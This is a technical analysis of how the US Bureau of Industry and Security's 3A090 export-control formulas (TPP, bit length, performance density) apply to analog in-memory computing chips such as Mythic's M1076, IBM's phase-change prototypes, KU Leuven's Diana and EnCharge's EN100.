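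Averaging doesn't remove programming errors, which are the same in every read. Gaining a bit with a better ADC also often takes less energy than averaging. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) reports that once noise is the limit, an extra ADC bit takes about four times the power, the same as averaging four reads. But according to the energy formula that Sun and colleagues use, this applies only at high resolutions. Going from 8 bits to 9 takes about 34% more energy per conversion, while going from 12 to 13 takes 3.8 times as much. The better ADC also leaves the bit length in the export formula unchanged.

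### Spreading a weight over several cells

Bit slicing raises precision by using more cells instead of more time. If each cell has 16 levels, two cells can hold an 8-bit weight. The weight 178, for example, is 11 × 16 + 2, so one cell stores 11 and its neighbor stores 2. The chip multiplies the first column's total by 16 and adds the second column's total.

Slicing also reduces the resolution the ADCs need. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* calculates that a column of 256 cells with 32 levels each needs 13 bits to distinguish every possible total. By the same arithmetic, a column of 256 one-bit cells needs 9 bits.

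Each extra slice takes up a column that could have held another weight, so the rate of finished MACs falls. If an array performs 300 trillion MACs per second with 8-bit inputs and one 4-bit cell per weight, its TPP changes as follows:

| Cells per weight | Weight bits | Trillions of MACs per second | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 300 | 8 | 4800 |
| 2 | 8 | 150 | 8 | 2400 |
| 4 | 16 | 75 | 16 | 2400 |

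Going from two cells per weight to four doesn't change the TPP, because the longer weight exactly makes up for the lost speed. If the software can choose the number of cells, the one-cell mode sets the chip's TPP at 4800, and the more precise modes can't raise it.

Ordinary slicing assumes that each cell holds its digits accurately. In *Science* in 2024, Yang and colleagues described a method that avoids this assumption by having each new cell correct the errors of the cells before it. Suppose the target is 10 and the first cell ends up at 9.6. The second cell's current counts for a tenth as much, so its target is 4. If it ends up at 4.3, the total is 10.03, and a third cell would then have to correct by −0.03. The second cell cuts the error from 0.4 to 0.03, even though it is about as inaccurate as the first.

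This makes the weight's bit length harder to determine, because the second cell's contents depend on the value the first cell ended up storing and aren't a fixed set of binary digits. The number of cells per weight is still a design choice that the maker can document, and adding cells still slows the chip, so the one-cell mode would usually set the rating here as well.

### Refining an answer in several rounds

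Analog hardware can also reach high precision through iterative refinement, which means correcting an approximate answer. *Mixed-Precision In-Memory Computing* uses this method to solve Ax = b for x, where A is a matrix and b is a known list of numbers. The analog part finds a rough x. A precise digital processor then computes how far Ax is from b, r = b − Ax. The analog part solves Az = r for z, and the system adds this correction to x.

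With single numbers, the equation might be 4x = 10, with the answer 2.5. If the analog part always comes out 10% too low, the rounds go like this:

| Round | Remaining error r | Correction | New x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.225 | 2.475 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.0225 | 2.4975 |

Each round cuts the error tenfold, though the analog part itself becomes no more precise. Eight rounds would bring the error below one part in 2²⁴, which is 24-bit precision.

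In the 2017 design, the analog part finds each correction through a series of matrix-vector multiplications, so its MACs are easy to count. *Stable iterative refinement algorithms for solving linear systems* (2023) simulates a noisy crossbar on 2000 × 2000 matrices. Multiplying a vector by one of these matrices takes 4 million analog MACs, and each calculation of r takes another 4 million precise ones.

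The precision of the final x shouldn't affect the bit length, because that precision comes from repeating short operations, which software can also do on a digital chip. BIS doesn't rate a 16-bit graphics processor at 64 bits just because a program can combine its results into a 64-bit answer.

### Solving an equation in one step

Some circuits find x without a series of multiplications. Ulmann and colleagues describe a crossbar with amplifiers that feed its outputs back to its inputs. In effect, it runs the 2 × 2 example backward. The user supplies currents of 5 and 11 µA, and the amplifiers adjust the row voltages until the columns carry those currents. The circuit settles at 0.3 and 0.1 volts, which represent the original inputs, 3 and 1.

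In a 2025 *Nature Electronics* paper, researchers at Peking University combined such a circuit with bit slicing and iterative refinement, using resistive memory chips with 3-bit cells. One analog circuit finds a rough solution, and another performs the precise multiplications needed to correct it. The researchers solved equations with 16 × 16 matrices to 24-bit precision by dividing the matrices into blocks.

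The multiplications in this system fit the export formula. A 24-bit number fills eight 3-bit cells. If the inputs also arrive in 3-bit pieces, each full MAC consists of 64 smaller ones. Counting these as 64 separate 3-bit MACs instead of one 24-bit MAC would overstate the TPP by a factor of 64 × 3 / 24 = 8.

The solving step is harder to fit in. In D = A × B + C, the computation that the February 2025 text counts, A and B go in and D comes out. In the feedback circuit, the matrix and the column totals go in, and the voltages come out. There are at least three ways to count it:

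- as nothing, because the circuit computes B from D instead of D from B
- as one MAC per cell, because each cell's final current is still a voltage times a conductance
- as the MACs that a digital chip would need for the same job, about n³/3 for an n × n matrix by the standard method

For a 16 × 16 matrix, these three counts are 0, 256 and about 1365 MACs. The gaps grow with the size of the matrix. A hypothetical circuit that solved a 2000 × 2000 system in one microsecond would have a TPP of 0, 64 or about 42,700 at 8 bits.

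The literal wording favors the first count. The second is more cautious, matches what the cells physically do, and is close to the 2N − 1 count of October 2022. The third would rate a chip by the digital work it replaces, which BIS doesn't do for any other kind of chip.

How BIS reads the definition of a MAC won't matter much for most hardware, because the same cells can usually multiply as well as solve equations. The exporter would then calculate the TPP from the multiplication mode, which doesn't have to wait for a feedback loop to settle and is probably faster. The reading would matter only for a chip that can only solve equations.

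## Chips that mix analog arrays and digital processors

Few analog in-memory computing chips consist of analog arrays alone. The arrays multiply inputs by stored weights, but a neural network also requires other calculations between matrix-vector products, and designers usually leave those to digital circuits on the same chip. The export formula rates each processing unit on the chip separately and adds the results.

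### What the arrays leave to digital circuits

After each product, a layer applies an activation function, such as replacing every negative result with zero. Many networks also normalize a layer's outputs, shifting and rescaling them to keep them in a convenient range. Language models use attention, which works out how relevant the words in a text are to one another. Attention multiplies two sets of numbers that the network has just calculated from the text, so neither can be stored in the array in advance. To do this multiplication in the array, the chip would have to reprogram its cells for every new text, and flash and phase-change cells are slow to program and wear out with repeated programming.

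Digital circuits also combine partial sums. A 3 × 3 filter over 256 channels needs 2304 inputs for each output. If the array has 1152 rows, the chip takes two steps, and an adder combines the two ADC readings.

*A Programmable Neural-Network Inference Accelerator Based on Scalable In-Memory Computing* (Jia, Ozatay and colleagues, 2021) describes a 16-nanometer chip with digital circuits next to the analog arrays in every core. *End-to-End DNN Inference on a Massively Parallel Analog In Memory Computing Architecture* (2022) proposes a larger system in which each analog unit shares its memory with a group of digital cores.

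The digital part can easily become the bottleneck. Even if an array did 95% of a network's work instantly, the other 5% would limit the speedup to a factor of 20.

### The Diana chip

Diana is an experimental hybrid chip designed by MICAS, a research group at the Belgian university KU Leuven. It has a digital core with 16 × 16 processing elements, an analog array with 1152 rows and 512 columns, and a small general-purpose processor that controls both (MICAS, 2022).

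*HTVM* (Van Delm, Vandersteegen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the digital core performs up to 256 MACs per clock cycle on 8-bit numbers. The array uses SRAM cells, with 7-bit inputs and ternary weights (−1, 0 or 1). The chip's journal paper, *DIANA*, lists these weights as 1.5 bits and the array's outputs as 6 bits. The 1.5-bit figure doesn't affect the bit length in the export formula, because the inputs are longer.

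MICAS assigns a layer to the digital core if it needs high precision or would leave much of the array empty. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters fills 576 rows and 64 columns, or one sixteenth of the cells. The chip can use some of the empty cells by working on several positions in the image at once. The later layers of an image network tend to fill more of the array because they have more channels than the early ones (IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine, 2022).

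Van Delm and colleagues ran four small benchmark networks on Diana at 260 MHz. The table gives the time for one run in milliseconds. In each case the general-purpose processor handled whatever the other units couldn't.

| Task | Digital core | Analog array | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting | 1.75 | 13.51 | 1.69 |
| Person detection | 5.68 | 40.67 | 5.82 |
| Image classification | 1.19 | 1.53 | 1.12 |
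| Anomaly detection | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

The digital core was faster than the array on all four tasks. The first two networks contain many layers that filter one channel at a time. The array doesn't support these layers, so the slow general-purpose processor ran them. The other two networks have few channels, and loading new weights into the array for each layer takes time.

### Diana's TPP

*Marsellus* (2023), a paper on a rival chip, gives the array's peak speed as 29.5 TOPS. That corresponds to about 25 million steps per second. For the digital core, *Marsellus* gives 0.18 TOPS, while *Siracusa* (2023) gives 0.14 TOPS. At 256 MACs per cycle and 320 MHz, the top clock speed listed in *Marsellus*, the core would reach 0.16 TOPS.

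No source gives a MAC rate for the general-purpose processor, so the table assumes one 32-bit MAC per cycle at 320 MHz.

| Unit | Peak TOPS | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog array | 29.5 | 7 | 206.5 |
| Digital core | 0.14 to 0.18 | 8 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| General-purpose processor | 0.00064 | 32 | 0.02 |
| Total | | | about 208 |

Diana stores activations in 8 bits, but 7 is the better bit length for the array. The array's converters work on 7 bits and drop the lowest one, according to *Precision-aware Latency and Energy Balancing on Multi-Accelerator Platforms for DNN Inference* (Risso, Burrello and colleagues, 2023). With a bit length of 8, the analog term would be 236.

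Without the analog term, Diana's TPP is less than 1.5. Whether that term belongs in the total depends on what BIS meant by "digital processing units". Diana is far below the lowest 3A090 threshold either way, but a chip with 24 copies of the design would have a TPP of about 4990 with the analog terms and no more than about 35 without them. The higher total would put the chip in 3A090.a under the February 2025 thresholds.

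### Peaks that may not coincide

In the February 2025 text, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to calculate a TPP for each processing unit and add them. Each TPP uses that unit's own bit length. Suppose a data center chip has a digital processor that performs 75 teraFLOPS on 16-bit numbers and analog arrays that perform 450 TOPS on 8-bit inputs. Their TPPs are 1200 and 3600, which add up to 4800. Multiplying the combined speed of 525 by the longer bit length would wrongly give 8400.

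The chip's classification depends on which terms the exporter includes:

| Terms included | TPP | Result under the February 2025 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4800 | 3A090.a |
| Only the larger | 3600 | Depends on performance density |
| Only the digital processor | 1200 | Below every threshold |

A maker might want to count only the larger term, arguing that the two units never run at the same time. Software often does run them one at a time. The compiler that Van Delm and colleagues wrote for Diana makes a network's operations run one after another. Risso, Burrello and Jahier Pagliari (2024) note in *Optimizing DNN Inference on Multi-Accelerator SoCs at Training-time* that when each layer of an ordinary network is assigned to a single unit, only one unit is active at any time.

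But other software can run Diana's two cores at the same time. In a 2023 paper, Risso and colleagues divided each layer's output channels between the cores, so that both worked on the same inputs at once. This cut latency by up to 31% compared with simpler ways of dividing the work, and lowered accuracy by 0.32%. IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine describes another method, in which small pieces of an image pass through several layers in turn and the cores work on different layers at once. The magazine reported about 40% lower latency with this method on one image network. A chip with Diana's layout should therefore have both terms in its TPP, whatever its current compiler does.

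A chip is a harder case if its hardware prevents its analog and digital units from running at full speed together. The text makes no exception for such chips, so read literally, it still requires adding the two theoretical peaks, even though the chip can never reach that total.

If the analog and digital units cannot run at the same time because they share arithmetic circuits, a maker can fairly call them one unit with two modes. For a unit with several bit lengths, BIS takes the highest TPP, not the sum. The argument is weaker if the obstacle is a limit on power or heat, because a customer with better cooling might get around it.

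### Adders and scaling circuits

The adders that combine partial sums shouldn't count as separate units, because the factor of 2 in the formula already covers one addition for every multiplication. An output with 2304 inputs takes 2304 multiplications and 2303 additions. The formula counts two steps of a 1152-row array as 2304 multiplications and 2304 additions, which already includes the addition that joins the two partial sums. The same reasoning applies to the circuits that shift and add the results of bit-serial steps.

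Normalization is different because, in a trained network, it often consists of multiplying each output by one number and adding another, which is the computation the formula counts, D = A × B + C. Diana's array passes its results to a digital stage that handles 64 outputs in parallel, according to eeNews Europe's *Axelera shows DIANA analog in memory computing chip*. If each of the 64 lanes could do one 8-bit MAC per cycle at 320 MHz, the stage would add 0.33 to the TPP, or less than 0.2%. Van Delm and colleagues list normalization among the functions that the analog accelerator supports, but Risso and colleagues say in their 2023 paper that Diana has no hardware for it, so they build the scaling into the weights beforehand. In that case, normalization adds nothing to the TPP.

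These small circuits could matter more for whether 3A090 applies at all. Under the whole-chip reading, if an adder counts as a digital processing unit, the entry would cover almost every analog chip with ADCs. But an adder that can't multiply has no TPP of its own, so calling it a processing unit is hard to justify. Diana's general-purpose processor and digital core clearly qualify as digital processing units.

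### Performance density and counted area

If a data center chip's TPP is below 4800, its classification also depends on its performance density. The area used to calculate that density, which BIS calls the "applicable die area" in the February 2025 text, includes only logic dies (single pieces of silicon) with non-planar transistors.

In a planar transistor, the gate that switches the current lies flat on top of the silicon. In a FinFET, the most common non-planar type, the current flows through a thin upright fin and the gate wraps around it. Most chipmakers adopted FinFETs around the 16- and 14-nanometer generations.

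Chips with a higher density face stricter controls, so a larger counted area helps the maker. The table shows the February 2025 thresholds for chips designed or marketed for data centers.

| TPP | 3A090.a if the counted area is | 3A090.b if it is larger, up to | Neither if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | about 270 mm² or less | 500 mm² | over 500 mm² |
| 2000 | about 338 mm² or less | 625 mm² | over 625 mm² |
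| 2400 | about 405 mm² or less | 1500 mm² | over 1500 mm² |
| 3600 | about 608 mm² or less | 2250 mm² | over 2250 mm² |

The largest die area that 3A090.b covers jumps from 750 to 1500 mm² at a TPP of 2400, because the paragraph's minimum performance density falls from 3.2 to 1.6. Common lithography machines can't expose more than about 858 mm² at once, so a data center chip on one ordinary FinFET die falls under either 3A090.a or 3A090.b once its TPP reaches 2400.

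BIS probably excluded planar dies from the area calculation so that makers couldn't lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon. A chip with a TPP of 3000 and 500 mm² of FinFET logic has a density of 6.0 and falls under 3A090.a. If planar area counted, the maker could add a 500 mm² die made on an old planar process, which would halve the density to 3.0 and move the chip to 3A090.b.

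### Chips with no counted area

This definition is a problem for chips made entirely on a planar process, such as flash-based analog chips. *ISSCC 2022*, a trade report, describes a 40-nanometer flash chip from Mythic that measures 16 × 12 millimeters. None of its 192 mm² counts toward the applicable die area, so the formula divides by zero and gives no result.

The problem affects only data center chips with a TPP of at least 1600 and under 4800, because density does not change the classification of other chips.

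A data center chip in this range could plausibly be classified in two ways. It could fall outside 3A090, because each of the relevant paragraphs requires a performance density at or above some figure, and a chip with zero counted area has an undefined density. Or its density could be treated as effectively infinite, because density rises as the counted area shrinks. With a TPP of 2000, a counted area of 10 mm² gives a density of 200, and 1 mm² gives 2000. At zero, the chip would then be far above the 5.92 threshold and in 3A090.a.

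The first answer fits the wording better. It also fits the likely purpose, because digital chips made with old processes are too large and use too much power to replace modern ones in a data center. Treating the density as zero would lead to the same result.

But analog arrays weaken that assumption about old processes. Diana uses GlobalFoundries' 22FDX, a planar 22-nanometer process. *Marsellus* gives Diana's area as 10.24 mm², so if planar area counted, Diana's density would be about 20, more than three times the threshold for 3A090.a. Eight copies on one die would have a TPP of about 1660 on 82 mm² of silicon. Such a data center chip would be in 3A090.a if it used FinFETs, but on a planar process it is probably in neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b.

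Diana's peak figures exaggerate its usefulness. *Marsellus* compares its own digital chip with Diana on two image networks and finds Diana only 2.3 to 5 times as energy-efficient, against a theoretical 50 to 100 times. On the smaller network, the digital chip took 1.05 milliseconds and Diana took 1.26, each at its most efficient setting. The digital chip's accelerator reaches 0.571 TOPS with 4-bit inputs and 2-bit weights, which gives it a TPP of about 2.3, roughly a ninetieth of Diana's. A high density on an old process is therefore weaker evidence of a capable chip when the TPP comes from an analog array.

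The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't say in the February 2025 entry what to do when the counted area is zero. It doesn't mention the point in its summary of the November 2026 rule either, nor does Morrison Foerster in its list of changes. Until BIS settles the question, a company that makes a planar data center chip in this range can't be sure it is free to export the chip.

### Memory above the transistors

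Resistive and phase-change cells can sit in the wiring layers above the transistors, with the converters and digital circuits underneath. The cells then take up little or no extra silicon, which makes the die smaller and raises its performance density.

A die's area counts if its transistors are FinFETs but not if they are planar, however complex the memory built on top of them. With FinFETs, the whole die counts, including the parts under memory cells and the parts with only analog circuits, because BIS includes "all die area".

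By contrast, if a maker stacks two separate 300 mm² FinFET logic dies, the counted area is 600 mm², although the stack covers only 300 mm² of the circuit board.

An analog in-memory die consists largely of memory cells, so it might be unclear whether it is a logic die or a memory die. BIS doesn't define "logic die" in the entry. The die does arithmetic in the product, so "logic die" seems right. A maker with a FinFET process would usually agree, because calling it a memory die would leave out the array's area and raise the performance density.

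### Analog and digital dies in one package

Flash suits older manufacturing processes and digital logic suits newer ones, so a maker may want to put the arrays on one die and the digital processor on another in the same package. BIS appears to treat the package as one integrated circuit, since it refers to "logic dies" in the plural when it defines the area and to the "final packaged IC" in its instructions for contract manufacturers.

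The exporter would then add the TPPs of both dies but count only the area of the non-planar one. Suppose the analog die has a TPP of 2000 and an area of 400 mm², while the digital die has a TPP of 100 and an area of 50 mm². If the analog arrays count and the package is for data centers, the results under the February 2025 thresholds are:

| Transistors | TPP | Counted area | Performance density | Paragraph |
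|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dies planar | 2100 | 0 mm² | undefined | Probably neither |
| Analog die planar, digital die FinFET | 2100 | 50 mm² | 42 | 3A090.a |
| Both dies FinFET | 2100 | 450 mm² | 4.7 | 3A090.b |

The package that combines an older analog die with a newer die gets the strictest classification, because the analog die's TPP counts in full but its area doesn't count. Making the arrays on a more advanced process would move the package to a less strict paragraph. This difference in treatment is hard to justify on security grounds, and BIS probably didn't have such packages in mind when it wrote the definition.

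The maker could avoid this result by selling the two dies in separate packages for the customer to mount on one board. The digital chip would then have a TPP of 100, and the analog chip would have a TPP of 2000 and no counted area. The connection between them would be slower and use more energy, but neither chip would clearly be in 3A090.

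## Mythic, IBM and EnCharge chips under the rule

None of the analog chips for which Mythic, IBM or EnCharge has published a speed reaches a TPP of 4800 at 8 bits. Only EnCharge's EN100 reaches 1600, the lowest threshold in the February 2025 text. EnCharge designed it for laptops and workstations, and that text exempts chips designed for those uses if their TPP is below 4800. For most of these chips, the bit length changes the TPP but not the classification. The bit length could change the classification of an EN100 marketed for data centers, and of the multi-die packages that Mythic's next generation makes possible.

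### Mythic's M1108 and M1076

Mythic's chips store weights in flash cells. The company's first product, the M1108, has 108 tiles, is made on a 40-nanometer process and draws 4 watts, according to Halfacree's *Mythic Starts Sampling an "Analog Computing" Deep Learning Accelerator*. Each tile is a flash array with its own ADCs and some digital circuits. The M1076, which followed in June 2021, has 76 tiles and stores up to 80 million weights, according to Vision Systems Design's *M1076 Analog Matrix Processor* (2022).

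Published speeds for the M1108 differ. Halfacree's headline gives 35 TOPS, but the article itself gives 45. *Mythic Launches industry-first AI analog matrix processor*, in Vision Systems Design, also gives 35. That figure fits better with the later M1076, for which Mythic (2021) claims up to 25 TOPS, or 0.33 TOPS per tile. The M1108 would run at 0.32 TOPS per tile if its total were 35 TOPS, and at 0.42 if it were 45.

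An earlier WikiChip Fuse article, *Analog AI Startup Mythic To Compute And Scale In Flash*, reports that a tile handles a 1000 × 1000 matrix within a few microseconds. This is also consistent with 0.33 TOPS per tile, since a matrix-vector product of that size takes two million operations, or about 6 microseconds at that speed.

The best public clue to the bit length is a remark by Steve Jurvetson, an investor who sits on Mythic's board. In the funding announcement Mythic (2025), he says the company's technology can do "an 8-bit multiply and add" in a single transistor. At 8 bits, the M1076 has a TPP of 200 and the M1108 a TPP of 280. A board member's remark is thin evidence for an export classification, but the exact bit length makes little difference here because the M1076 would need 64-bit inputs at full speed to reach even 1600.

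The digital circuits in Mythic's chip add little to its TPP. Mythic's *Breakthrough AI Inference at the edge* lists a small 32-bit processor and a vector engine (a circuit that applies one instruction to several numbers at once) in every tile. If each vector engine did 16 MACs per cycle on 8-bit numbers at 500 MHz, all 76 together would have a TPP of about 10. To reach a TPP of 1600 on their own, the vector engines would have to run at 200 TOPS, eight times what Mythic claims for the whole chip.

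Mythic's current chip, the M1, has the same 25 TOPS and 80 million weights as the M1076, so its TPP is also 200. Mythic aims it at cars, robots, drones, security cameras and other small devices.

### IBM's two phase-change chips

IBM's chips are research prototypes with no intended market. More data is available on the 64-array chip, which IBM made on a 14-nanometer process. It takes 8-bit inputs, stores weights as conductances and returns 8-bit outputs.

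Le Gallo and colleagues give its peak speed as 63.1 TOPS when it handles positive and negative values together (one-phase mode) and 16.1 TOPS when it separates them (four-phase mode). The 64 arrays perform about 4.2 million MACs per step, so at two operations per MAC, 63.1 TOPS means one step every 133 nanoseconds.

At 8 bits, the TPP is about 505 in the fast mode and 129 in the slow one, and the formula takes the higher value. Büchel and colleagues' simulations suggest an effective precision of about 4 bits for the weights. Using 4 bits instead would lower the TPP to about 252 and 64. That estimate isn't a measured effective number of bits for either mode, and the slow mode's real precision may well be higher.

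IBM Research describes the circuits beside each array as "lightweight digital processing units", almost the phrase BIS uses in 3A090. These units apply activation functions and rescale the outputs, and a larger digital unit in the middle of the chip handles more complex operations. Under the whole-chip reading, the presence of these digital units would be enough to bring the arrays into the total. IBM's wording is weak evidence of what BIS meant, because IBM was describing its hardware rather than interpreting an export rule.

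The digital units beside the arrays do very little multiplying. An array returns 256 outputs per step. If a digital unit rescales each output with a single MAC, it does one MAC for every 256 in the array, which gives these units a combined TPP of about 2 at 8 bits. The central unit would add to this, but IBM Research doesn't present it as a matrix processor.

The other chip, from the 2023 *Nature* paper on speech recognition, has about 35 million phase-change devices in 34 arrays. It passes values between arrays as pulse durations, so its bit length is harder to determine than its speed. If four devices hold each weight, the chip performs about 8.8 million MACs per step. With pulses of up to 255 nanoseconds, set in one-nanosecond increments, it would run at about 69 TOPS and have a TPP of about 550 at 8 bits.

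This estimate is rough, because the pulses could be shorter and the step time includes other work. But to reach 1600 at 8 bits, the chip would have to complete a full step in every array in under 88 nanoseconds, or under 44 nanoseconds if its pulse durations counted as 4-bit inputs.

### EnCharge's EN100

EnCharge's chip adds up charge on capacitors instead of adding up currents. Flaherty, in *PCIe cards tap analog in-memory compute for low power AI inference*, reports that the capacitors are made from the chip's own metal wires, so they need no special manufacturing steps. EnCharge makes the chip on a 16-nanometer process. It announced the chip in May 2025 as a small one-chip M.2 card for laptops and a larger four-chip PCIe card for workstations.

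| | M.2 card | PCIe card |
|---|---|---|
| EN100 chips | 1 | 4 |
| Claimed speed | over 200 TOPS | about 1000 TOPS |
| Maximum card power | 8.25 W | 40 W |
| Memory | 32 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 68 GB/s | 272 GB/s |

The memory figures are exactly four times as large on the PCIe card as on the laptop card, but the speed is closer to five times. Each chip on the PCIe card runs at about 250 TOPS and gets up to 10 watts. EnCharge probably uses the same chip on both cards and runs it faster where more power is available. Since the formula uses the theoretical peak, a chip that can run at 250 TOPS should be rated at 250 even on the laptop card.

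EnCharge AI's *EN100* doesn't give a bit length for the 200 TOPS, but it lists the processor cores' efficiency as up to 40 TOPS per watt at 8 bits. At that efficiency, 200 TOPS would take 5 watts and 1000 TOPS would take 25, both well within the cards' power limits, so the claimed speeds are probably for 8-bit numbers. If so, the TPP per chip is 1600 at the laptop speed and about 2000 at the workstation speed.

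The first figure equals the lowest threshold in the February 2025 text, which is "1600 or more", so a chip at 1600 meets it. An exporter this close to a threshold needs the exact rate, and "200+" and "approximately 1 PetaOPS" are too imprecise.

EnCharge's EN100 also supports 4-bit numbers. If the chip runs twice as fast on them, its TPP stays the same, but the speedup could be larger. In the slides *The 1000X Play for 2035*, EnCharge's chief technology officer writes that AI hardware has gained "quadratic benefits" from lower precision over the past decade, meaning that halving the bits can quadruple throughput (Gopalakrishnan, 2025). If this held for the EN100, its 4-bit mode would have a TPP of 3200 to 4000, still below 4800.

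The effective bits are harder to determine. Gopalakrishnan claims accuracy identical to 8-bit digital hardware, but that describes how well networks perform and isn't a measurement of ENOB. The dot products in the SRAM array that Gonugondla and colleagues simulated had 4.7 effective bits. An EN100 with that precision would have a TPP of about 1175 at 250 TOPS, below every threshold. EnCharge would find it hard to argue for that rating while advertising 8-bit accuracy to customers.

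The company's marketing also weakens a second argument, that the arrays aren't digital processing units. According to Gopalakrishnan, the hardware "looks and feels like a digital tensor-core", the matrix unit of a graphics processor. Unlike Mythic's flash arrays, it can load new weights as it works, which makes operations such as attention practical. The slides are as much a sales pitch as a technical document, but a BIS official could quote them in support of the converter reading.

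### Mythic's next generation

Mythic (2025) announced $125 million in new funding and named data centers among its markets, alongside cars, robotics and defense. Its next chip, Vanguard, is due in 2027. Mythic's *Analog Era, Scaled Up* describes it as an analog die and a digital die that work as one unit:

- The analog die, on a 28-nanometer process from GlobalFoundries, has 30 million flash cells and 4096 ADCs.
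- The digital die, on a 5-nanometer process from TSMC, handles control and other high-performance work.

According to Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from SST* (2026), Mythic's next chips, for both small devices and data centers, will use flash cells from a Microchip subsidiary. Mythic (2026) also announced that it had bought Videantis, a German designer of digital processors.

Mythic promotes this generation's efficiency, 120 TOPS per watt, more than its speed, so outsiders can only estimate its TPP. Mythic says in *How it works* that one chiplet (a small chip meant to be combined with others) runs on 0.7 watts. At 120 TOPS per watt, the chiplet would reach 84 TOPS, or a TPP of 672 at 8 bits.

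The ADC count makes this plausible. If each column has 1024 cells, one conversion by all 4096 ADCs completes about 4.2 million MACs. The analog die would reach 84 TOPS with each ADC converting once every 100 nanoseconds, which is slow for an ADC.

But the estimate may be several times too high, because efficiency figures often leave out part of the chip. Mythic gives the energy of one MAC as 17 femtojoules, which works out at 118 TOPS per watt, so its headline figure may cover little more than the multiplications. Gopalakrishnan gives about 150 TOPS per watt for EnCharge's MACs alone on 16-nanometer silicon. The company claims 40 for its processor cores, and its laptop card reaches about 24. Multiplying 150 by the card's 8.25 watts would give about 1240 TOPS, six times the speed EnCharge claims.

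An exporter should not calculate TPP this way, since the maker knows the real rate. For outsiders, the estimate is useful mainly as a likely upper limit. For example, Mythic's planned Starlight sensors, which have built-in analog chips, use less than one watt, so even at the full 120 TOPS per watt their TPP would be under 960.

### The ratings side by side

The table gives the TPP of each chip under four approaches. "Nominal" means the length of the input code, which is the bit length under the definition BIS published in October 2023, provided the weights have no more bits than the inputs. "Fixed 8" is the value BIS assigned to analog units in October 2022, applied here to the datasheet speed. For the flash chips, the last column gives the TPP per effective bit, because the estimates of about 4 bits come from other kinds of memory.

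| Chip | TOPS | Digital part only | Nominal | Fixed 8 | Effective bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic M1108 | 35 | about 14 | 280 | 280 | 35 per bit |
| Mythic M1076 and M1 | 25 | about 10 | 200 | 200 | 25 per bit |
| IBM 64-array, one-phase | 63.1 | about 2 | 505 | 505 | about 252 (4 bits) |
| IBM 64-array, four-phase | 16.1 | under 1 | 129 | 129 | about 64 (4 bits) |
| IBM 34-array | about 69 (estimate) | small | about 550 | about 550 | about 275 (4 bits) |
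| EnCharge EN100, laptop speed | 200 | small | 1600 | 1600 | 1600 (8 bits, if the company's accuracy claim holds) |
| EnCharge EN100, workstation speed | about 250 | small | 2000 | 2000 | 2000 (same assumption) |
| Mythic chiplet | up to about 84 (estimate) | depends on the 5 nm die | up to 672 | up to 672 | 84 per bit |

The nominal and fixed columns are identical because all these chips use, or appear to use, 8-bit inputs, which matches the value of 8 that BIS chose in 2022. For these chips, the larger disagreement is over whether the arrays count at all. The EN100 has a TPP of 1600 or more if they do, and a small fraction of that if they don't.

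All the chips in the table are fast enough for the lower-tier entry 3A991.p, whose limit is 8 TOPS at any bit length.

### The data center exclusion

In the February 2025 text, the Bureau of Industry and Security excludes a chip from both 3A090.a and 3A090.b, regardless of its performance density, if its TPP is below 4800 and its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. A laptop chip with a TPP of 4700 is therefore outside both paragraphs however small its die is, but a data center chip with the same TPP on a small FinFET die is in 3A090.a.

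The exclusion depends on how the maker designs and markets a chip, so a laptop chip keeps its classification even if a buyer puts it in a server. A chip designed for laptops but marketed for data centers doesn't qualify for the exclusion. The entry doesn't define "data center."

The exclusion also depends on TPP, so the bit length could in principle decide whether a chip qualifies for it. The table shows the input bit length each chip would need, at its claimed speed, to reach each of the two thresholds.

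| Chip | Bits needed for 1600 | Bits needed for 4800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythic M1076 and M1 | 64 | 192 |
| Mythic M1108 | about 46 | about 137 |
| IBM 64-array, one-phase | about 25 | about 76 |
| EnCharge EN100 at 200 TOPS | 8 | 24 |
| EnCharge EN100 at 250 TOPS | 6.4 | 19.2 |

Mythic's two older chips and IBM's 64-array chip don't need the exclusion. No plausible bit length brings them to 1600, so they are outside 3A090 even if someone markets them for data centers. Mythic writes in its description of the M1076 that the design "easily scales to deliver server-class compute in data centers". Such a statement could be a problem for a company that relied on the exclusion.

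The EN100 needs the exclusion. As long as it qualifies, the bit length doesn't matter, because its TPP at the claimed speeds stays below 4800 at 4, 8 or 16 bits.

If an exporter counted the work of each one-bit cell as a separate MAC, the TPP would be eight times as high, at 12,800 to 16,000, and the exclusion would no longer apply. That count would be hard to justify unless EnCharge advertised a one-bit mode.

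EnCharge has a good case that the EN100 isn't a data center chip. The launch announcement describes its use in laptops, workstations and edge devices, and stresses that users won't have to rely on the cloud. Gopalakrishnan says the focus is AI PCs and "physical AI", meaning robots and similar machines. However, EnCharge also promotes the PCIe card for "on-prem servers", which a company runs on its own premises. A single server in an office isn't a data center in the usual sense, but a room full of them might be, and a customer could buy the same card for either.

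If EnCharge lost the exclusion, the chip's TPP of about 2000 would put it in 3A090.a unless its counted area were above about 338 square millimeters. A die that large is unlikely, because the laptop card measures only 22 × 80 millimeters and also holds 32 gigabytes of memory. With a bit length of 4 at the same speed, the TPP would be 1000 and 3A090 would not control the chip. The EN100 is therefore the only announced chip for which a small change in marketing could make the need for a license depend on the bit length.

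ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a law firm's account of the 2025 rules, also describes the exclusion as covering chips under 4800 that aren't for data centers. Neither the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of its November 2026 rule nor Morrison Foerster mentions a change to it. The exclusion probably still applies, but an exporter should check the current note because the EN100's classification depends on it.

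### Cards, packages and chiplets

3A090 covers integrated circuits, so the exporter rates each chip on a card separately. The EN100 workstation card runs at about 1000 TOPS, which would give it a TPP of about 8000 if it were a single chip, but it carries four chips, each rated at about 2000. Mythic offers a card with four M1076 chips and 100 TOPS (Mythic 2021), and has announced one with up to 16 chips and 400 TOPS. The 16 chips on the larger card have a combined TPP of 3200, but each is rated at 200.

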